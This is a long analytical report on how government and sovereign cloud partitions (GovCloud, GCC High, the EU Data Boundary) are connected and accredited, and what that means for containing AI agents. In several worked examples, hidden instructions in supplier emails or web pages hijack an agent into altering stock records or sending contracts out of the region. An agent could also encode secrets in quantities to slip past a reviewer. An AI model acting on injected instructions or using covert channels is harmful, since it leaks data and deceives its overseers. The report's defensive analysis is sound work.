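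Microsoft's *Configure cross-tenant synchronization* explains that, once both sides have agreed, a synchronised user can by default function like any internal member of the target tenant unless an administrator chooses guest status instead. The source tenant also keeps authority over the account. If a government administrator blocks a synchronised account because an agent is misusing it, synchronisation enables the account again as soon as somebody changes that user's record in the source tenant. To keep the user out reliably, the government side has to stop the synchronisation, or the source side has to remove the user from it.

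Dadzie lists further controls that customers can add: multi-stage approvals, time limits, periodic reviews, and a check for proof of US citizenship before an account crosses into GCC High. These controls establish that the right person has access for a current reason. An agent that later acts with that person's token is covered by the same approval, even if the approver never considered the agent.

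### Authentication across AWS partitions

AWS does not let a role in one partition trust a role in another, so customers have to connect the partitions by other means. For staff, AWS recommends a single identity provider, a service that signs people in and confirms their identity to each partition. An employee signs in once, chooses the commercial or GovCloud accounts, and receives temporary credentials for that partition. The same employee can obtain credentials for both partitions.

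AWS's guide to signing in across the two partitions describes the alternatives. A customer can keep separate user pools, so that staff need two logins and no common system authenticates them. It can also use a sign-in service in the commercial partition to authenticate users directly to GovCloud, but then whoever controls that service can influence who enters GovCloud. AWS suggests this second arrangement for organisations with only a few GovCloud accounts, mainly because it takes too much administration on a larger scale. The guide advises customers to avoid a shared external provider if their rules require complete separation of identity and access.

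Customers can also use central sign-in in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud by connecting their existing source of staff identities. If that source is outside the EU, it helps determine who can sign in to the customer's accounts, even though AWS's own identity system is inside the EU.

Programs need a different method. The older method was to create a long-lived key in one partition and store it in the other, where anyone who found it could use it until somebody revoked it. Gaj notes that this still works but requires exceptions from audit rules. AWS now recommends that a program present a certificate from an authority the target partition is configured to trust, and receive a short-lived credential in return. The customer chooses which authority to trust and what the resulting role may do. The program must still protect the private key behind its certificate, which is itself a long-lived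 secret.

The direction of the link also affects which partition an agent could enter. AWS News Feed (2025), which summarised Reed's post, reports that the recommended design fetches data from the commercial partition into GovCloud. The program in GovCloud therefore has a way into the commercial partition. The commercial side needs no GovCloud credential, so an agent that searched the commercial account would find nothing from this link that gave it access to GovCloud.

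Since August 2026, programs in the European Sovereign Cloud have also been able to identify themselves with short-lived tokens to outside services, which AWS says include other cloud providers, online software and customers' own applications. The feature removes a reason to store passwords for outside services in the partition, but it gives an agent there an official way to prove its identity elsewhere. The outside service must still accept the tokens, and the agent needs a network connection to it.

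### Paired GovCloud accounts

AWS ties every GovCloud account to exactly one commercial account for billing, service and support, and the owner cannot decline this link. A company that groups its commercial accounts into an organisation can also request new GovCloud accounts from the organisation's management account. Each request creates a GovCloud account and a paired commercial account with the same email address.

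According to AWS's GovCloud documentation, when a GovCloud account is paired with a commercial account, only the commercial account joins the commercial organisation. The GovCloud account starts as a standalone account and can join only an organisation inside GovCloud. AWS also creates an administrative role in the new GovCloud account, which the GovCloud account linked to the commercial management account can use. *Sovereign failover* less precisely describes GovCloud accounts as "paired into a commercial organization", which might suggest that commercial administrators control them.

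Bills, support matters and requests for new accounts cross the link between a commercial AWS account and its paired GovCloud account, but ordinary administrative authority does not. The commercial management account authorises new GovCloud accounts, and the customer must meet AWS's US eligibility rules. An agent that controls the management account might order a new GovCloud account, but the pairing alone would not let it read the stock records in an existing one.

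AWS recommends using the commercial partner account only for signing up and billing, so that a customer can later transfer or close the GovCloud account without disturbing other work. This also gives agents little reason to use the commercial account. AWS also advises customers not to put export-controlled information in resource names, descriptions or labels, because some of that data may leave GovCloud in normal operation. An agent could do this by accident if it named a storage area after its contents.

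The European Sovereign Cloud does not offer this pairing. Customers must put their accounts there in a separate organisation, although they can reuse the automation that sets their policies. AWS considers the separation useful for customers who may have to operate from that partition alone.

### The SolarWinds campaign

In 2020, intruders used US government agencies' own identity links to get into the agencies' cloud services. The campaign is named after SolarWinds, a company whose Orion software many agencies used to monitor their networks. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports in *Cybersecurity* (2022) that Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds and, through Orion, into several agencies' networks.

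Orion was a valuable target because monitoring software needs broad visibility into other systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) explained in *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* that Orion typically used many highly privileged accounts, so an intruder who controlled it could move into any other systems that trusted those accounts. CISA also found cases that began with guessed passwords or poorly protected administrative credentials rather than Orion.

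Some victims had set their cloud services to trust an identity system that they ran on their own premises. In some of these systems, the intruders gained control of the signing key and used it to forge tokens that the cloud services accepted. CISA's *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* describes this as moving "through trust boundaries" to steal sensitive data. In some cases the intruders also added credentials to cloud applications so that they could return.

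The boundary between the agencies' local networks and their cloud tenants failed. The National Security Agency (NSA) stressed in *Detecting Abuse of Authentication Mechanisms* (2020) that the techniques did not in themselves reveal a design flaw in identity federation or cloud identity services. The cloud was only as secure as the local system it was configured to trust. In the Storm-0558 intrusion, by contrast, the stolen key belonged to Microsoft, and Microsoft's mail system omitted a check.

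CISA describes the victims' clouds only as Microsoft 365 and Azure environments and does not say whether any were in a separate national cloud. A separate cloud would not have helped much if its tenant trusted the same compromised system, because the forged tokens would have carried a signature the tenant was configured to accept.

On 13 December 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion devices. Those agencies had to follow separate instructions, but CISA advised other organisations that rebuilt Orion to use each cloud-hosted copy to monitor only its own cloud and to give on-premises copies no cloud accounts. This made central monitoring less convenient, but a compromised copy would no longer have privileges everywhere. GAO found that agencies had preserved different amounts of data, which limited the evidence investigators could collect.

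Microsoft now identifies federation and account synchronisation as the two main routes from a compromised local network into its cloud. It recommends disabling federation with local systems where possible, creating administrator accounts only in the cloud, and giving synchronised accounts no more than ordinary user permissions. Microsoft wrote this advice for links with local networks, but it applies equally well between clouds, because a commercial administrator, or an agent with that administrator's permissions, can change accounts that a government tenant accepts through synchronisation.

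### One agent and forty pairs

A graph can show how much a customer's arrangement connects. In this example, each node is an account, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first may access the second. The supply office has five systems in the commercial partition, including its orders and supplier mail, and eight in GovCloud, including the stock records. Each system has its own account. At first, no arrow crosses the boundary and no account has access on both sides, so no path connects the partitions.

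The office then builds an agent to compare orders with stock and gives it read and write credentials for all 13 systems. This adds one node and 13 arrows. The agent can now move information in either direction between any of the five commercial systems and any of the eight government ones, so it connects 5 × 8 = 40 pairs of systems. A sixth commercial system would need only one more credential but would add eight pairs. Administrators who approve credentials one at a time see 13 reasonable requests without anyone having to approve the 40 connections.

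If a supplier's email contained hidden instructions, the agent might alter the stock records or copy the records into its reply. GovCloud would still refuse every commercial credential, but the agent would present the right credential to each partition and carry information between them in the text it was working on. The provider's boundary would be intact, but the customer's arrangement would no longer keep the partitions separate for that agent.

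Giving the agent read-only access to the five commercial systems would help. It could bring information into GovCloud but could not write stock records into a commercial system or email them. But the supplier's instructions could still reach the agent, and it could still damage the government records.

A stronger arrangement uses two agents, one with credentials for the five commercial systems and one with credentials for the eight government systems. The agents communicate only through a form that accepts a product number and a quantity, and a person or a simple program reviews each entry.

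| Arrangement | Pairs that one agent connects by itself | Pairs connected through the reviewed form |
|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 |
| One agent with all 13 credentials | 40 | 0 |
| Two agents that cannot communicate | 0 | 0 |
| Two agents with the reviewed form | 0 | 40 |

In the last arrangement, all 40 pairs still have a path between them, but only through the form, so closing it would break every path. A hijacked commercial agent could submit a false quantity and might cause a bad order, but it could not pass on the supplier's written instructions. An agent could also encode a secret in a series of quantities, which makes the form a legitimate channel of the kind Lampson described. The reviewer can make this slower and easier to notice by limiting the number of entries and rejecting implausible ones.

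The second agent is of little use if the two agents have another connection, such as a shared file store. The office therefore has to count both direct and indirect paths, as well as the credentials each agent holds. If it uses one software pipeline to install programs in both partitions, the pipeline has access to systems in both. An agent with permission to change the pipeline's code could affect all those systems without holding a credential for any of them.

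## Provider staff and government accreditation

A cloud provider has its own pipeline into every partition it runs. The provider's engineers write the storage and identity software, install new versions and repair faults. If an outsider or an outsider's agent took control of this pipeline, they could enter a partition without any customer's credential. Customers cannot inspect most of this work, so they rely on the provider's staffing promises and on government accreditation.

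### How a provider maintains a partition

Isolated clouds generally run the same software as ordinary ones. According to DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025), the Defense Department's rulebook for cloud companies, even a cloud for Secret data should be an exact or close copy of the provider's commercial product, on dedicated equipment. A fault or unauthorized code in a new release can therefore reach the isolated cloud through official updates.

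The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which accredits cloud services for US agencies, addresses such changes in *Key Security Indicators* (2026). It says providers should test changes automatically as they deploy them, log them, and, where reasonable, replace running components with fresh copies instead of editing them in place. These practices expose accidental and undocumented changes. They offer less protection against a malicious change that passes the tests, because the deployment pipeline will install it everywhere.

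Some faults appear only on live systems, so an engineer has to read logs or enter commands there. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer, told the American investigative news organisation ProPublica that only the staff who work on an underlying cloud service know enough to fix it. If those specialists live abroad, the provider can train a second team in the permitted country, which is expensive, or find a way for the specialists to work on the partition from outside.

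Providers also keep powerful "break-glass" accounts for emergencies. If the identity system fails, engineers may be unable to sign in or get approval in the usual way, so they need an account that does not depend on that system. Such an account bypasses ordinary controls by design, so the provider has to guard it closely and investigate every use.

Staff vetting is meant to keep untrustworthy people away from all these routes. The Defense Department tightened its rules in June 2026. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that advises cloud companies, explains that the department now counts all provider staff with access to the systems as administrators. At Impact Levels 4, 5 and 6, these staff need a Tier 3 federal background investigation. Level 6 also requires US citizenship and eligibility for classified access. InfusionPoints advises companies to include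 access through automation and shared tools when they trace who has access, since these can bring more people within the rule. An AI agent that a provider used for maintenance would have no citizenship or personal history to investigate, so vetting could cover only the people responsible for it.

### Who operates each cloud

Providers promise different things about their staff. The US statements below come partly from replies that the companies gave to ProPublica in July 2025.

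| Cloud | What the provider promises | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| AWS GovCloud (US) | Only US citizens administer it, from within the United States | Who writes the software they install |
| Google's sensitive US government systems | Support staff meet US rules on location, citizenship and clearance | Who writes the software |
| Oracle's services for US federal customers | No Chinese support | Support from other countries |
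| Azure Government, in Microsoft's February 2025 security plan | Screened staff escort anyone unscreened | Who the unscreened people are and where they work |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | EU residents operate it | The operators' nationality; who writes the software |
| Azure in China | 21Vianet, a Chinese company, operates it | How far Microsoft's engineers help with faults |

The American promises depend mainly on citizenship, the European one on residence, and the Chinese one on who employs the operators. A European government may care most that its own courts have authority over the operators, and a residence rule achieves this. The rule does not settle whether a foreign court could compel the parent company to disclose data.

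In China, a customer relies on 21Vianet to run the cloud honestly and on Microsoft to write sound software. This arrangement makes it harder for Microsoft's administrators to interfere, but 21Vianet may need Microsoft's specialists to fix the deepest faults because it did not write the software. The partnership then faces the same support problem as any other isolated cloud, a problem that Microsoft handled poorly in the United States.

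### Digital escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers abroad, including in China, for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department required people who handled its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. Officials had raised the possibility of Microsoft hiring Americans to do the work. Indy Crowley, who negotiated for Microsoft, told ProPublica that this would have made the move to the cloud too expensive, and that escorts were "the path of least resistance".

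A session began when an engineer abroad filed a request to work on a fault. A "digital escort", an American with a security clearance, picked up the request and met the engineer on a video call. The engineer briefly described the job, such as updating a firewall or installing a fix, and sent the commands, which the escort pasted into the government system.

Many escorts could not judge what they were pasting. One contractor, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts who handled hundreds of sessions a month with engineers in China. Its January 2025 job advertisement offered pay from $18 an hour and made a Secret clearance the main requirement, while technical skills were only preferred. The company told ProPublica that it evaluates candidates' technical abilities and trains them. One of its escorts said a harmful update would certainly be caught, but had "no idea" whether it would be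 caught before it did damage.

Erickson, who worked on the system, gave a similar account. He wrote that if an engineer supplied a harmful script with an innocent name such as "fix_servers.sh", the escorts would have no idea, although he thought it could disrupt only a limited range of systems. He saw the escort's main task as preventing engineers from viewing passwords or customer data. An escort could also witness a suspicious session and end it. The arrangement was therefore better at protecting sensitive data from view than at preventing harmful changes.

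Microsoft replied that its global staff had "no direct access to customer data or customer systems" and that escorts received specific training. It also cited automated code reviews and an internal process called Lockbox, in which a US-based employee reviews requests for safety. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort idea, said audit logs could reveal problems and considered the remaining risk minimal. The claim about direct access is accurate in the narrow sense that the engineers did not type into the systems themselves, but an engineer whose commands another person enters without understanding them has much of the same power. It is hard to judge how much the other safeguards reduced that power, because Microsoft declined to explain how Lockbox works.

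The practice extended beyond the Defense Department, where it covered data at Impact Levels 4 and 5. A week after the first article, ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used a similar arrangement in the Government Community Cloud (GCC), whose customers included parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. Microsoft confirmed this. ProPublica later found that the arrangement also covered GCC High. GCC High's separate identity system would not have blocked the commands, because the escorts who entered them had valid access.

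Microsoft said it had disclosed the escorts to the government. ProPublica obtained the security plan the company submitted to the Defense Department in February 2025, which describes escorted access two-thirds of the way through its 125 pages. The plan mentions "non-screened personnel" but not that some were foreigners working abroad. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) accepted the plan. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, partly blamed the government for not asking "the perfect question".

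No public evidence shows that an escorted engineer misused this access. ProPublica reported the security risk but acknowledged that it was difficult to know whether any attack had taken place. According to ProPublica, in August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Microsoft a letter of concern, ordered an outside audit and opened an investigation into whether the China-based staff had put anything in the code. The department has published no finding from that investigation. The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Access to DoD Cloud Computing Environments by Contractors* (March 2026) announced a further inquiry, which Congress had required, into contractors in countries of concern. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on the 2023 email theft does not mention escorts, but this is not evidence either way, because two former members told ProPublica that they did not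 recall the Board discussing them.

The repairs came in stages:

- **July 2025.** Microsoft announced that it would stop using engineers in China for the Defense Department's clouds, and soon suggested that it would do the same for GCC.
- **September 2025.** The department limited the work to people from "non-adversarial countries", according to ProPublica. Escorts had to be technically qualified in the system concerned. Logs had to identify both people, the countries they came from, every command and every changed setting.
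- **December 2025.** Congress barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other countries of concern from any direct or indirect access to the department's clouds, even under supervision, as GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) explains.
- **June 2026.** The department's revised guide restricted escorting to physical visits by people such as cleaners, who have no electronic access. InfusionPoints reads it as ruling out escorts as a substitute for eligible support staff.

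Federal guidance on maintenance in secure offices already said that escorts should be technically qualified. Microsoft had adopted the use of escorts for the cloud without making sure that they were.

### Approving commands without understanding them

A supervisor who approves commands without understanding them is a weak check, whether a person or an AI agent wrote them. An organisation that has a person approve an agent's actions can easily put that person in the escort's position. Suppose the military supply office's agent proposes a script to tidy up old stock records, and the clerk who has to approve it cannot read scripts. If the script also opens the records to strangers, the clerk will probably still approve it, because the clerk has only its reassuring name and the agent's summary to go on. If hidden text in a supplier's invoice has hijacked the agent, the summary can't be trusted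 either.

The clerk can still help by refusing requests that have nothing to do with the job, noticing when requests come at odd hours or in unusual numbers, and stopping the work when something breaks. The September 2025 logging rule would also help, since a qualified colleague could later read exactly what the agent ran.

The comparison has limits. Microsoft's engineers were employees whom the company could question or dismiss, and the main fear was that a foreign state would pressure them. An agent has no family or employer for a state to threaten, but any document it reads may contain instructions it might follow, and it can propose commands much faster than a person can read them. Many agents also act directly with their own tokens, so no human, qualified or not, relays their commands.

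Approval works better when the person approving a request can judge its effect. In the earlier example of two agents connected by a form, a stock clerk who cannot program could recognise an absurd quantity of boots. To approve a script, the clerk would need a qualified colleague to check it, or a system that accepted only a few routine changes.

### What FedRAMP and the Impact Levels examine

The US government created FedRAMP in 2011 so that agencies could share one security review of a cloud service. The provider hires an accredited assessor to check the service against a standard set of security controls. FedRAMP reviews the results, and each agency then decides whether the service meets its needs. The provider pays the assessor, which a former government official compared to a restaurant hiring its own health inspector. Kratos, which assessed Microsoft's clouds, denies that clients can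 buy a result.

FedRAMP used to label services low, moderate or high according to the harm a security failure could cause. In May 2026 it replaced these labels with Classes A to D. FedRAMP warns that a class indicates the assurance a provider supplies, "not the level of security or protection provided". A company with excellent security may choose a lower class to avoid the cost of more reporting.

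The Defense Department adds its own requirements to FedRAMP's. The January 2025 version of its guide set them out by Impact Level:

| Impact Level | Information | FedRAMP level it built on | Main connection for department users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or less sensitive unclassified information | Moderate | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate, with extra controls | The department's unclassified network |
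| 5 | More sensitive unclassified information, including national security systems | High, with extra controls | The department's unclassified network |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | High, with extra and classified controls | The department's Secret network |

Authorisation has two steps. DISA first examines the provider's service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorisation. An official responsible for the system that will use the service must then accept the risks of using it. For the supply office, DISA would examine how AWS protects the storage service, while the office's official would consider who can read the stock records and what the agent can do to them.

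An AI service that runs on another company's authorised cloud benefits from that cloud's protections but still needs its own provisional authorisation. The department can also authorise an enterprise service once, and all the department's components may rely on that authorisation. This avoids repeated paperwork, but the official who signs the authorisation can hardly foresee every agent that staff will later build with the service.

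### The GCC High review

FedRAMP reviewed GCC High for most of five years, then authorised it even though the reviewers had not obtained the evidence they wanted. ProPublica reconstructed the review in 2026 from internal memos, emails, meeting minutes and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020 and sent it to FedRAMP that April. FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data-flow diagrams, which show how information travels between servers and where software encrypts and decrypts it. Microsoft objected that this was too difficult for the whole product, so the reviewers suggested starting with Exchange Online, its email service. After some months, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy, but it did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. "We never got past Exchange,"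 one reviewer recalled. Members of the review team said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail.

The diagrams matter for containment because knowing that the identity system is separate is not enough to tell whether someone already inside could read data moving between servers. An assessor would also need the diagrams to determine what an intruder or a runaway agent could intercept.

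A former reviewer said two assessors hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they could not get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denied that it would approve a product it could not fully vet and said Microsoft submitted all the required diagrams. Coalfire declined to respond.

The Storm-0558 email theft briefly made FedRAMP stricter with Microsoft. ProPublica reports that the intruders had entered GCC, which FedRAMP had authorised, and this is consistent with Microsoft's account. A White House official asked FedRAMP for a briefing, and in October 2023 the programme's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the GCC High review. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft but still lacked the diagrams. The Justice Department, which already depended on the product, sided with Microsoft at a meeting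 that December.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in the summer of 2024. His team set aside the argument over diagrams and tried to examine other evidence, but got through only Exchange Online and Teams, two of the product's many services. The team found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them, and reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

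FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team reasoned that refusing would affect the many agencies already using it, and that authorising it with conditions would at least allow continued oversight. A cover report warned agencies of the deficiencies and unknown risks.

Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout, has since met the conditions, and never received the team's harshest findings. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, conceded that Microsoft's diagrams had always lacked something but blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for them. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, did not answer questions about GCC High, but told ProPublica that the programme's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide for themselves.

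The authorisation is hard to defend by that standard too, because the reviewers complained that they had too little information. It gives little evidence that GCC High is secure, though the reviewers' findings, such as a missing diagram, don't prove that it is insecure. The agencies that relied on the authorisation were often less able than FedRAMP to check the system's security. FedRAMP itself now has about two dozen employees and an annual budget of $10 million, its lowest in a decade.

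### Accreditation of AI services

FedRAMP has nevertheless moved quickly on AI. In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that the programme would prioritise conversational AI services for federal workers. The FedRAMP (2025) criteria require central sign-on, automated account management, role-based access and usage analytics. A provider must also guarantee that information a model learns from a customer's data stays in the customer's environment unless the customer agrees otherwise. The other conditions concern demand from agencies, availability through a government purchasing scheme and speed. None of the criteria covers how the model behaves or what it can do through software tools.

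Several AI services have since gone through FedRAMP's faster process, called 20x. In *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*, Will (2026) reported in November that Perplexity, an AI search company, had received the first full Class C certification. ChatGPT held a pilot certification in the same class, Google's Gemini for Government had one in Class B, and Anthropic had begun the process. Perplexity advertises live web search within its certified environment, so an agency that uses it has an approved channel to the web, like the one Gemini's search feature opened on GenAI.mil.

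Models can also change after a service is accredited. In August 2026, OpenAI offered its GPT-5.6 models to government users through ChatGPT Enterprise, which already had FedRAMP authorisation. Kelley (2026) reports in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that one of OpenAI's advanced models had taken part in an autonomous digital attack only weeks earlier. An authorisation that mainly covers accounts, data handling and the provider's procedures can remain in place while the model becomes much more capable.

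The full 20x list of security indicators does not mention AI or agents, but some of its general requirements would help contain an agent. Providers must limit network traffic in both directions, give accounts only the access they need, including accounts used by software, and secure privileged accounts after suspicious activity. But an assessor checks these measures in the provider's own service. The certification would therefore be the same whether an agency used the service for an agent that reads a single folder or for one that can delete a database and send email.

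FedRAMP's rules leave that difference to the agency, whose authorising official accepts the risk of the configuration the agency chooses and the connections it enables. An official could require tests in which someone plants hostile instructions in a document or gives the agent an opportunity to exceed its task, but FedRAMP's guidance does not. In FedRAMP's public change log (FedRAMP, 2026), the entries from January 2025 to mid-November 2026 mention AI only in connection with the priority scheme. The defence act of December 2025 does require security rules for AI systems, but GovWin IQ's summary refers to their infrastructure and supply chain, not to tests of behaviour.

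The closest thing to such a test is the National Security Agency's search for ways a new model might escape its environment. But examining a model before approval cannot cover the connections that staff give their agents afterwards. Checking those connections depends on the agencies' own monitoring. In June 2026, GAO found that some of the agencies it reviewed did not fully monitor the security controls on their cloud systems, and that some had not documented how they would respond to or recover from an incident.

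## Data-residency regions and where an agent's data goes

Many customers, especially in Europe, ask a cloud provider where their data will be before they ask who vets the staff or accredits the service. AI agents make this question harder to answer because, during one task, an agent may send parts of the same document to a model, a search engine and an outside company, and different location rules may apply to each.

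### Storage, processing, staff and law

Providers use "residency" and "sovereignty" for four separate promises: to store data in a particular place, to process it there, to have local staff operate the service, and to keep the data beyond the reach of foreign law. A customer can get one of these without the others.

Storage location is the easiest thing for a provider to promise. Under Microsoft's *Privacy & Security Terms*, if a customer sets up its Microsoft 365 tenant in Germany, Microsoft will store the customer's mailboxes, SharePoint and OneDrive files, Teams chats and saved Copilot conversations only in Germany. The promise covers data "at rest", meaning on a disk, so it does not prevent a computer in another country from reading and processing a file.

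Microsoft (2025) undertakes to process as well as store customers' data within the European Union and the European Free Trade Association (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland) under its EU Data Boundary, completed in February 2025. The contract excludes preview versions of services and Microsoft 365 tenants with a paid add-on that spreads data over several regions. It also lets Microsoft copy usernames and email addresses elsewhere, send some data abroad to detect attacks, and use network routes that occasionally pass outside the boundary.

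Microsoft's employees and contractors outside Europe may connect to systems inside the boundary to operate, repair and secure them. Microsoft notes that European privacy law treats this access as a transfer, even though the data stays in a European data centre. Microsoft grants access only for a specific task, from restricted computers that keep no lasting copy of the data. Many services also let customers require their own approval for each request.

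*Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes further supervision that Microsoft announced in October 2026. A European partner will use a tool called Data Guardian to oversee Microsoft engineers' remote logins, and a second tool will keep tamper-evident records of that access. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud makes a stronger promise, because its operators are themselves EU residents. The value of Microsoft's oversight also depends on whether the partner's staff understand what the engineers are doing, which many of Microsoft's digital escorts did not.

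None of these arrangements gives immunity from foreign law. A US company could store and process data in Frankfurt, employ only Germans there, and still receive an order from a US court.

### Where the model runs

Inference is the step in which an AI model turns a prompt into an answer. It needs expensive chips that are often in short supply, so providers prefer to send each request wherever they have spare capacity.

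Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models, offers both geographic and global routing. According to AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference*, a request tied to the EU stays in EU regions, but the prompt and answer may leave the region where the customer's data is stored. If AWS keeps any of that text to detect abuse, it does so in the region that processed the request. Geographic routing would satisfy a rule that data must stay in the EU, but might break a rule that it must stay in Germany.

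AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4* (2025) explains that global routing can send a request to any supported commercial AWS region. According to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles*, the list of possible destinations for an existing geographic profile will never change, but the list for a global profile may change as AWS adds regions. A customer that checked every destination before approving global routing would therefore have to check new ones as AWS adds them.

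Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, has a comparable feature called "flex routing", which lets inference for European customers run in the United States, Canada or Australia when demand is high. Microsoft turns it on by default for eligible tenants created after 25 March 2026 and advises older customers to check their setting. According to a Microsoft notice, republished as itelio's *Enabling Flex Routing in the EU and EFTA*, the company would start enabling it for tenants in the region on 17 April. An administrator can turn it off, which keeps inference inside the boundary even at busy times.

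Inference may run outside the region shown in a service's address. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude models had a Swedish address on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, but that the deployment type allowed inference anywhere. InfoQ took this detail from a practitioner's comment, but Microsoft has acknowledged since July 2024 that Foundry's "global" deployments may process data outside the boundary.

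### Outside model suppliers in Copilot

Copilot uses models from Anthropic as well as ones that Microsoft runs itself. In January 2026, Microsoft turned Anthropic's models on by default for most commercial customers, but generally left them off in the EU, EFTA and the United Kingdom because Anthropic processed the data in the United States. However, a separate setting for Copilot in Excel and PowerPoint was on by default for tenants created in those countries after 25 March, and Microsoft stated that this processing also took place outside the boundary.

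These rules are changing this month. Lamanna (2026) announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that processing for Claude in Copilot would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. He said the main setting was off by default in the EU and EFTA. Nine days later, Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) reported that on 9 December Microsoft would turn the models on for every tenant in the region whose administrator had not disabled them. Neither article includes a promise to complete the move by that date, so some customers may have the models before processing moves inside the boundary.

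The most advanced Claude models, such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, have a separate setting that remains off. Anthropic requires the ability to retain data from these models, and Microsoft's customer agreement does not cover what Anthropic stores. A ministry that wants the most capable agent may therefore have to give up contractual protection it has for weaker ones.

In Microsoft's public log of changes to the boundary, most entries from 2023 and 2024 record older services, such as Teams and SharePoint, ending their transfers of data abroad. But most of the new exceptions since April 2024 concern AI, including Foundry's global deployments, Anthropic's models and, in April 2026, Copilot.

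### One task and its six calls

Suppose a German ministry's supply office has a Microsoft 365 tenant in Germany. An official asks Copilot to compare the office's boot contract with recent news about the supplier, check the supplier's credit rating and draft a recommendation. Copilot calls several other systems to do this.

The agent first retrieves the contract from SharePoint, using the official's permissions. Microsoft must store the file in Germany and process it within the boundary, subject to the general exceptions, such as remote maintenance.

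Copilot then adds relevant passages to the official's question and sends everything to a model. The contract's text therefore goes wherever inference runs. If flex routing is on and demand is high, a model in Canada may process the delivery terms while the file remains in Germany. Microsoft encrypts the text on the way, but the model can't process it in encrypted form.

To find news, Copilot writes a query of a few words and sends it to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which runs in data centres around the world. Neither the EU Data Boundary nor Microsoft's main data protection agreement applies to these queries. Microsoft removes the user's and tenant's identifiers and does not send whole documents, but the query can draw on a document the user has open or named. In one of Microsoft's examples, Copilot reads an internal strategy paper, identifies its theme as clean energy policy, and puts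 those words in the query. The supply office's query might likewise reveal that someone is worried about late boots from a particular company.

Web search is on by default for commercial tenants and off by default in the US Government Community Cloud, and administrators can change either setting. They can also search a log of the exact queries, which would help them investigate an agent that had put confidential words into its searches. The exception is just as broad for agents that organisations build themselves on Foundry. Microsoft warns in its terms that when these agents use Bing, customer data "will flow outside Customer's compliance and Geo boundary".

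The credit rating comes through a connector to Moody's, one of the outside companies whose data Microsoft makes available to Copilot. The connector queries Moody's system during the task, using the official's identity. Topedia Blog's *Federated Copilot Connectors will reach General Availability in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that Microsoft's data protection agreement does not cover data from these connectors, so customers should check the outside company's terms on residency. Administrators had seven days to review the connectors and disable unwanted ones before users received them.

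Copilot stores what it remembers about the official, such as a preference for short memos, in a hidden folder of the official's mailbox. Microsoft applies the mailbox's security and compliance policies to these memories, and its storage commitment for mailboxes should keep them in Germany. But Copilot may add a memory to a prompt during a later task, and the memory would then be sent wherever the rest of the prompt goes.

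Microsoft's systems also produce diagnostic logs of the task. The company keeps much of this data in Europe but combines some of it worldwide to measure service quality and detect attacks, usually after replacing names with codes. It stores the security data mainly in the United States. If the agent fails and the office opens a support case, Microsoft may store the case title outside Europe, along with a description of the fault if engineers take over. The office should keep contract details out of the title and the description.

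| Call | Where the data may go | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Document retrieval | Storage in Germany; processing in the EU and EFTA | Must stay, apart from the general exceptions |
| Model inference | The US, Canada or Australia at busy times; the US for Anthropic's models until their processing moves | Depends on settings |
| Web search | Bing's data centres worldwide | Depends on a setting; no residency promise when on |
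| Outside connector | Wherever the other company handles the request | Depends on a setting and that company's terms |
| Stored memory | The user's mailbox in Germany | Must stay, apart from the general exceptions |
| Diagnostic logs | Partly the US and other regions | May leave |

An administrator can close most of these routes out of the region by turning off flex routing, Anthropic's models, web search and outside connectors. The office would lose current news and credit ratings, and Copilot might respond more slowly at busy times. Once Anthropic's processing has moved to Europe, the location of the ordinary Claude models should no longer be a problem.

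### An agent in Frankfurt and a database in Virginia

The EU Data Boundary limits only what Microsoft does with a customer's data. If a user or administrator starts a transfer out of the boundary, for instance by emailing somebody in Ohio, Microsoft "won't restrict such customer-initiated transfers from happening". Businesses that trade abroad need to make such transfers. But an agent that works through an official's account also acts as the customer. If hidden text on a supplier's web page caused the agent to email a contract to a stranger outside the boundary, Microsoft would probably class this as a customer-initiated transfer, and its published rule makes no exception for hijacked agents.

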